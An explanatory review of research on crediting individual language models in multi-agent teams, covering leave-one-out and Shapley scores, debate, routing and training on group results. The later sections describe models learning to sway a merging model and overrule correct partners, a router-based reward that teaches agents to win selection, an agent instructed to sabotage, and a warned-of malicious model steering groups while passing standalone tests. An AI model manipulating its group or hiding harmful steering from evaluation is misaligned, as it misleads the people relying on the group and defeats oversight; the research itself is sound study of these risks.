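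Suppose a router sends every question to a model that can answer it, if there is one. Out of 100 questions, model A gets 80 right, and model B gets 78 of the same 80. Model C gets only 40 right, but 10 of those are questions that A and B both miss. C also misses the 2 questions that A gets right and B gets wrong. The group gets 90 right. It would get 88 without A, 90 without B, and 80 without C, so the leave-one-out scores are 2 for A, 0 for B, and 10 for C, even though C is the weakest model alone. A real router makes mistakes, and C's score falls each time the router sends it a question that it gets wrong and A or B would get right.

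### Compositional strength

Feng and colleagues tested how common such reversals are. They define a model's "compositional strength" as its Shapley value in a game where a coalition's value is the score it gets on a task with a given method of collaboration. They estimate it with the leave-one-out score, using five pools of models:

| Pool | Models |
|---|---|
| Specialised | Four small Qwen2.5 models, for general use, mathematics, coding and long texts |
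| Open, 8 to 30 billion parameters | Seven models from several developers |
| Open, over 100 billion parameters | gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Nemotron 3 Ultra |
| Proprietary | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Academic | Eight research models, each trained for a different task |

Of the twelve collaboration methods, four route questions, four have the models exchange text, for example in a debate, and four train the models or some component of the system. One of the training methods is LLM-Blender, in which one model ranks the candidate answers and another fuses the best three. The twelve datasets cover general knowledge, reasoning, coding, science, and cultural knowledge and safety. Fixed rules or code tests scored every answer, so no AI judge could favour a particular model's style. The researchers kept the fusing model the same throughout. By default,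 LLM-Blender would have used the first model in the pool to fuse answers, so removing that model would also have changed the aggregation rule.

They then correlated standalone scores with leave-one-out scores in each of the 15 combinations of pool and family. Twelve showed no significant relationship. The other three, all in the specialised and academic pools, had rank correlations of at most 0.29. The relationship was much stronger in the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub.

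### What the correlations compare

Each data point in this analysis is one model on one dataset with one method, and each correlation pools all the datasets. Pooling mixes differences between models with differences between datasets, which can hide a relationship that holds within every dataset. Suppose two models score 90 and 94 on an easy dataset, with leave-one-out scores of 1 and 2. On a hard dataset they score 30 and 40, with leave-one-out scores of 3 and 6. The better model contributes more on both datasets, but the rank correlation across all four points is −0.6 because groups have more room to improve on the hard dataset.

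The significance test has a related weakness. It shuffled scores within each model, which leaves the average differences between models in place. If some models were better than others and also contributed more on every dataset, the shuffled data would show the same pattern, and the pattern would not come out as significant. An organiser choosing between models for one task needs the correlation within each dataset and method, averaged over all of them, which Feng and colleagues could calculate from the scores they already have.

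The finding also concerns leave-one-out scores, and Shapley values might have given a different answer. Feng and colleagues checked how well one approximates the other by running all 16 coalitions of the four specialised models on four datasets with four methods. The correlation was 0.66 between the scores' values but only 0.42 between their ranks.

Even those figures overstate how good the estimate is. With four models, the leave-one-out score is one of four equally weighted parts of a Shapley value. If the parts were uncorrelated and varied equally, the leave-one-out score would still have a correlation of 0.5 with the Shapley value. A Shapley value also includes the model's standalone score, so it is linked to standalone accuracy by construction, while a leave-one-out score is not. The weak correlations therefore don't show that standalone accuracy is a poor guide to a model's Shapley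 value. They are more relevant to an organiser deciding which model to drop from a full group.

### Small test sets and similar models

Noise can also hide a real relationship. Four of the twelve datasets have fewer than 140 test items, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has 99. If removing a model changes whether the group is right on 10 percent of those 99 questions, the leave-one-out score has a standard error of about 3.2 percentage points. If the models' true contributions had a standard deviation of 2 points and a correlation of 0.5 with standalone accuracy, noise of that size would cut the measured correlation to about 0.27.

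Many of the true contributions were probably small. On KernelBench, a 125-item test of writing faster code for graphics processors, no method gave any pool an average contribution above 3 points. But noise probably isn't the whole explanation, since four other datasets have at least 1,000 items. With 1,172 items, the standard error in the example would be 0.9 points.

The models in a pool may also have been too similar for accuracy to matter much. In *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied a group with a much wider range of skill: four agents using Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. For each task, every agent proposes a short plan, all the agents rate the plans, and the system carries out the one with the best balance of estimated value and cost. In a second version, cheaper agents that lose the first round can revise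 their plans after seeing winning and losing plans from similar tasks.

The researchers calculated each agent's share of the total Shapley value. The easiest tasks take people up to 6 seconds and the hardest take 12.5 minutes to an hour.

| Tasks | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest searches, no memory | 22.0% | 23.9% | 24.1% | 30.0% |
| Hardest searches, no memory | 0.0% | 13.9% | 38.9% | 47.2% |
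| Easiest coding, no memory | 23.2% | 23.8% | 24.3% | 28.7% |
| Hardest coding, no memory | 0.0% | 9.6% | 24.6% | 65.8% |
| Hardest searches, with memory | 7.1% | 24.2% | 35.6% | 33.1% |
| Hardest coding, with memory | 9.3% | 26.5% | 33.8% | 30.4% |

Without memory, larger models contributed more at every level of difficulty in both subjects. On the easiest tasks, where the smallest agent was about 90 percent as accurate as the largest, the agents earned nearly equal shares of the credit. On the hardest coding tasks, the smallest agent was only 17 percent as accurate as the largest, which earned two thirds of the credit. This supports the idea that standalone accuracy predicts contribution well only when models differ a lot in skill.

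The comparison is limited because it uses Shapley values, which have a built-in link to standalone accuracy, and because the four models come from one family, so the small ones may have few abilities that the large one lacks. Memory also weakened the link, because small agents could borrow from plans that had won before. An agent can also contribute through its ratings and past plans, without doing the task itself. When Alazraki and colleagues removed an agent from a coalition, they removed these along with its bids.

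### Agents that share a role

An agent that is accurate on its own can add little to a team if another agent does the same work, even when every score is exact. In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied teams of agents that all ran GPT-5.4 but generally had different roles and tools. Across four benchmarks, the average rank correlation between leave-one-out scores and Shapley values ranged from 0.66 to 0.82, depending on how the researchers altered the agents. On WorkBench, a set of office tasks, it was 0.10 to 0.50. Two agents in that team both handled customer records and email, and the second added nothing once the first was present. Most of the team's leave-one-out scores were close to zero, as with the copied advisor in the worked example.

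The two scores agreed more closely in teams with an irreplaceable agent, such as the only programmer in a coding team. Both scores rank such an agent first, because any coalition without it fails. When Lu and colleagues kept the essential agent in every coalition and compared the scores of the others, the correlation fell by 0.11 on average. A high correlation can therefore come from the essential agent ranking first on both scores, and the order of the other agents can still be uncertain.

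Instead of removing an agent, an organiser could also give it a different underlying model or rewrite its instructions, and each change gives a different ranking of the agents. An earlier method used Shapley values based on removing agents to choose which agents' instructions to improve. When Lu and colleagues improved one agent chosen this way, the teams completed 44.2 percent of tasks. When they chose the agent by measuring how much the new instructions added, the teams completed 48.0 percent with leave-one-out scores and 49.1 percent with Shapley values. The leave-one-out version used 79 percent fewer tokens (units of text that a model processes).

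Asking a language model to predict how the team would do without one agent takes even less computation, but on PlanCraft, a planning benchmark based on the game Minecraft, the predictions did not match real runs in 30 to 52 percent of cases. Most of these errors were predictions of success where the smaller team failed. A stronger model's predictions were no more accurate.

Rankings can reverse when the organiser changes what she measures. Lu and colleagues replaced the model behind one agent at a time in a medical team. Replacing the specialist's model slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy but raised the team's score on medical ethics by 6 points. Replacing the safety reviewer's model lowered accuracy by 1 point and the ethics score by 8 points.

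### Tracing credit through one conversation

Removing or replacing an agent requires running the team again, and the other agents may then behave differently. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, propose SLIC, which uses only the original conversation. A language model traces each scored point in the final answer back through the messages to find which agents supplied it. SLIC then identifies which sets of agents would have been enough to produce that point and divides the credit with the Shapley formula. If one agent finds a piece of evidence and another turns it into the final statement, they share the credit equally, and an agent that only reworded the evidence gets none. If two agents find the same evidence, both get some credit, which they would not under leave-one-out scoring.

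In a test on 50 medical questions with three agents, Jiang and colleagues compared each method's ranking with the ranking from exact Shapley values. Rank agreement, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.81 for SLIC and 0.58 for leave-one-out scores. SLIC needed about 14 model calls per question, compared with 55 for leave-one-out scores and 96 for exact Shapley values.

The test suited the method because the three agents worked on separate parts of each question and did not react to one another. In teams with more interaction, there is no agreed answer to check against. SLIC measures what an agent contributed to the answer, which can differ from how much the team depends on that agent. Jiang and colleagues found that some agents supplied little content but could bring down the whole system when they failed. An organiser deciding which agent to protect from errors would need to test for this dependence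 separately.

### Discussion that dilutes expertise

Discussion can also stop an accurate model from contributing much. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four models discuss a problem for four rounds and then vote. In one set of tasks, borrowed from research on human teams, one member received the expert solution. One such task was to rank 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon. The teams' rankings had 79 percent more error than the expert's. Telling the teams who the expert was made no clear difference, and their error was still 82 percent higher than the expert's. Human teams in earlier research usually matched an expert once they knew who it was.

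A likely reason, based on the transcripts, is that members tended to propose a compromise between the expert's ranking and everyone else's. Teams that compromised more did worse. If a team of four gives each member's ranking equal weight, an expert can move the group only a quarter of the way towards the right answer, so even a member who is far better alone contributes only slightly more than the others. Compromising also limits the damage from a bad member. When one agent was instructed to sabotage the team, the team's score barely fell.

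Pappu and colleagues also tested teams on five benchmarks, using 100 questions from each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | MMLU Pro | GPQA Diamond | SimpleQA | Humanity's Last Exam | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote without discussion | 83 | 73 | 44 | 14 | 61 |
| Discussion, then vote | 86 | 76 | 51 | 28 | 63 |
| Discussion, with the best member named | 86 | 83 | 60 | 36 | 75 |
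| Best single model | 86.5 | 78 | 52 | 29 | 73.5 |
| At least one model right | 91.8 | 88.8 | 62.3 | 47.5 | 79.0 |

The paper's headline result is that teams fall 6.3 to 41.1 percent short of their best member, where "best member" means whichever model was right on each question (the last row of the table). Nobody could pick that model without knowing the answers. Compared with the best single model, the teams were 10.5 points behind on MATH-500 and 0.5 to 2 points behind on the other four benchmarks, which is well within the noise for 100 questions. When the teams were told which member was best for each question, they beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, but this hint also depended on the answers.

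Discussion did better than a simple vote on all five benchmarks. But Pappu and colleagues cite earlier work in which voting accounted for nearly all the benefit of debate, so the value of discussion seems to vary with the models and tasks. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) describes the wider evidence on teams as mixed. Teams tend to help when agents can divide a task into separate parts, and can do worse than a single agent when each step depends closely on the last.

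### Training a model on the group's result

If a model's accuracy on its own is an unreliable guide to its contribution to a group, developers could train it for contribution directly. Feng and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give answers that earn higher scores. Their method, compositional reinforcement learning, groups the model with partners whose weights stay fixed and rewards it based on the group's final answer, whether or not its own answer was right.

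The natural reward for an AI advisor would be the group's score minus the score its partners would have got without it. Measuring the partners' score would mean running them separately on every question. Feng and colleagues showed that this is unnecessary with a common training method that runs each question several times and compares each run with the average.

Let Rⱼ be the group's score in run j, and let b be the partners' expected score on that question without the model. The model's contribution in run j is Rⱼ − b. Its training signal is that contribution minus the average contribution over all the runs:

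(Rⱼ − b) − average of (Rₖ − b) = Rⱼ − average of Rₖ

Suppose four runs score 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the partners alone would average 0.4. Subtracting 0.4 from each score gives contributions of 0.6, −0.4, 0.6 and 0.6. Their average is 0.35, and subtracting that gives signals of 0.25, −0.75, 0.25 and 0.25. Subtracting the average raw score, 0.75, from each raw score gives the same four signals. Feng and colleagues also divide the signals by the standard deviation of the scores, which doesn't change when 0.4 is subtracted from every score.

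A model's leave-one-out score is the group's score minus the partners' score without the model. When the partners are fixed, the model can't affect the score they get without it, so raising its leave-one-out score is the same goal as raising the group's score. This holds only for the leave-one-out score. Training for a high Shapley value would also mean running the model in smaller groups.

### Rewards for groups in which every model learns

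Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) prove in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* that a developer can subtract any amount that doesn't depend on an agent's own answer from that agent's reward without changing the average direction of training. The probabilities of the agent's possible answers add up to 1, so a change in its weights that makes some answers more likely must make others less likely by the same total. The effect of subtracting the same amount for every answer therefore cancels out on average. This means contribution-based rewards can help only by making training less noisy.

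Rewarding only the agent whose answer the router picks does change the direction. Ben-Gal and Tong illustrate this with a router that picks agent 1 with probability 0.8 and agent 2 with probability 0.2:

| Who is right | Group's average score | Agent 1's average pay if only the chosen agent earns | Agent 1's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Agent 1 only | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
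| Agent 2 only | 0.2 | 0 | −0.8 |

When both agents are right, agent 1 adds nothing but still earns 0.8. When only agent 2 is right, agent 1 gets no penalty for reducing agent 2's chance of being picked. An agent trained on this reward learns to get picked over its competitors.

A shared reward pushes each agent in the right direction on average, but each agent's signal also depends on the luck of all the others, so the noise grows with the group. In experiments on school mathematics problems, a contribution-based reward gave no advantage over the shared reward with three agents. With nine agents, models trained on the contribution-based reward beat those trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. They also tolerated a learning rate twice as high. At that rate, 4 of 10 models trained on the shared reward ended up clearly worse than they started, while none of the models trained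 on the contribution-based reward did. The nine-agent test used a router that picked at random and agents that never saw each other's work, so the benefit could be different in a debate.

These results suggest that the method of Feng and colleagues might be improved by subtracting the score that the partners' answers in each run would have earned without the model. That score varies from run to run, so it would not cancel as the partners' average score on a question does, and subtracting it could reduce noise. The gain might be small with only three partners. In a debate, the partners' later messages depend on the model, so only their opening answers could safely be used.

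Feng and colleagues give every message in a run the same reward. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose splitting a successful group's score among its agents by Shapley value, then using an AI judge to divide each agent's share among its messages. This could discourage messages that add nothing, but Yang and colleagues have not tested it.

### What the training achieved

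Feng and colleagues trained Qwen 3.6 27B alongside three larger models, gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K3 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. They tested three ways of combining answers on eight tasks: LLM-Blender, debate, and SLM-MUX, which samples three answers from each model and chooses among them. The table gives average scores over the eight tasks.

| Training | LLM-Blender | Debate | SLM-MUX | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
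| None | 57.2 | 57.4 | 59.2 | 48.4 |
| Own answers, first method (GRPO) | 58.7 | 60.3 | 60.3 | 52.6 |
| Own answers, second method (DAPO) | 58.8 | 60.3 | 61.0 | 52.0 |
| None, but told how the group works | 58.8 | 59.5 | 60.6 | 49.8 |
| Imitating its part in successful group runs | 57.7 | 58.9 | 58.2 | 52.4 |
| Group's result | 62.0 | 61.4 | 64.6 | 52.3 to 54.7 |

Training on the group's result produced the best-performing group in 21 of the 24 combinations of task and method, and improved on the untrained model in all 24. The average gains were 4.8 points with LLM-Blender, 4.0 with debate and 5.4 with SLM-MUX. These averages were clear for all three methods, but individual results are less certain, because the 95 percent interval for the new score was entirely above the old score in only 11 of the 24 cases. The intervals also don't account for random variation between training runs.

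Training on the model's own answers usually helped the group too, in 19 of 24 cases with one method and 21 of 24 with the other. In one exception, it raised the model's own score on a multilingual test by 6.2 points but lowered the SLM-MUX group's score by 3.6 points. This was the worst of 48 comparisons, so chance may have exaggerated the drop. The same trained model raised the debate group's score on that test by 1.4 points and the LLM-Blender group's by 0.8, so any harm came from how the model worked with SLM-MUX's aggregation rule.

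Much of the gain from group training may come from the model answering better on its own. The training raised the model's standalone score in 21 of 24 cases, by 5.3 points on average. On GPQA-Diamond with LLM-Blender, the standalone score rose from 68.7 to 88.9 percent, while the group's score rose from 81.8 to 87.9 percent. The trained model alone therefore got one more question right than its group did.

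The SLM-MUX results show that the model trained on the group's result also learned something besides accuracy. It scored 52.3 alone, slightly below the 52.6 of the model trained on its own answers with GRPO, but its group scored 64.6, compared with 60.3 for the other model's group. If SLM-MUX favours a model whose three answers agree, the model may have learned to be consistent on questions it can answer and inconsistent on the rest, which would help the group without making the model more accurate.

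### Learning to sway the group

A model can also raise the group's score by making the merging model more likely to adopt its answers. Feng and colleagues describe a case where the untrained model disagreed with three partners that were all correct, and the merging model still adopted its wrong answer. They suggest that training changes how the model frames its answers for the models that read them. Training also made some answers much shorter, in one case going from 34,350 characters to 4,059. When the models debated, the share of questions that the model got right alone but the group got wrong fell from 5.1 to 3.6 percent after training.

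Rewarding a model for the group's result is safer than rewarding it for winning arguments, because it earns nothing by talking the group into a wrong answer. But the model can still learn to be too persuasive. Suppose that when it disagrees with its partners, it is right 60 percent of the time, they are right 30 percent of the time, and otherwise both are wrong. If the group follows the model in half of these cases, the group is right in 45 percent of them. If it follows the model in 90 percent, it is right in 57 percent, so the reward favours more influence. But the share of disagreements in which the model overrules partners who were right also rises, from 15 to 27 percent. Unless the model can tell when it is wrong, it will learn to push equally hard every time, much as a forecaster exaggerates when her forecast is averaged with others and gets too little weight.

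This kind of influence would make the group less accurate if the model had better partners. If the partners were right in 60 percent of disagreements and the model in 30 percent, following the model 90 percent of the time instead of half the time would cut the group's accuracy in those cases from 45 to 33 percent.

Feng and colleagues did not measure how often the trained model overruled its partners' correct answers. They also trained it without a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour, a penalty developers often use to limit unwanted side effects. Developers could check for excess influence by replacing the merging model after training and seeing whether the gain remains. Feng and colleagues warn that the same training could teach a malicious model to steer a group towards harm while appearing harmless alone, so a standalone test would miss the problem.

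### New tasks, methods and partners

Some of the gains carried over to new conditions. The group with the trained model beat the group with the untrained one by 7.5 and 4.8 points on two sets of questions from outside the training tasks. But the first set has only 40 questions, so the 7.5-point gain is three questions. On that set, the two models trained on their own answers lowered the group's score by 20 and 25 points. The researchers also took models trained with LLM-Blender and tested them with two other ways of combining answers. Group training improved on the untrained model in all four tests and was the best method in three.

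It is still unknown whether the gains carry over to new partners. Feng and colleagues tried stronger partners (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8), and the group's score on KernelBench rose from 17.4 to 25.4. On AssayBench, which tests predictions about gene experiments, group training raised the score from 4.4 to 5.5, while every alternative lowered it. But they retrained the model with these partners first, so the results show that the method works in a stronger group without showing whether a model trained in one group will help another. Putting the original trained model among the new partners would test that without further training.

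The results also omit the partners' score without the model. Training doesn't need that score because it cancels out, and since it stays the same, the group's gain equals the rise in the model's leave-one-out score. But the leave-one-out score could have started below zero, because all three original partners were larger than the model. If it started at −6, a gain of 4.8 points would still leave the group better off without the model. An organiser deciding whether to include the model would have to run the partners alone.
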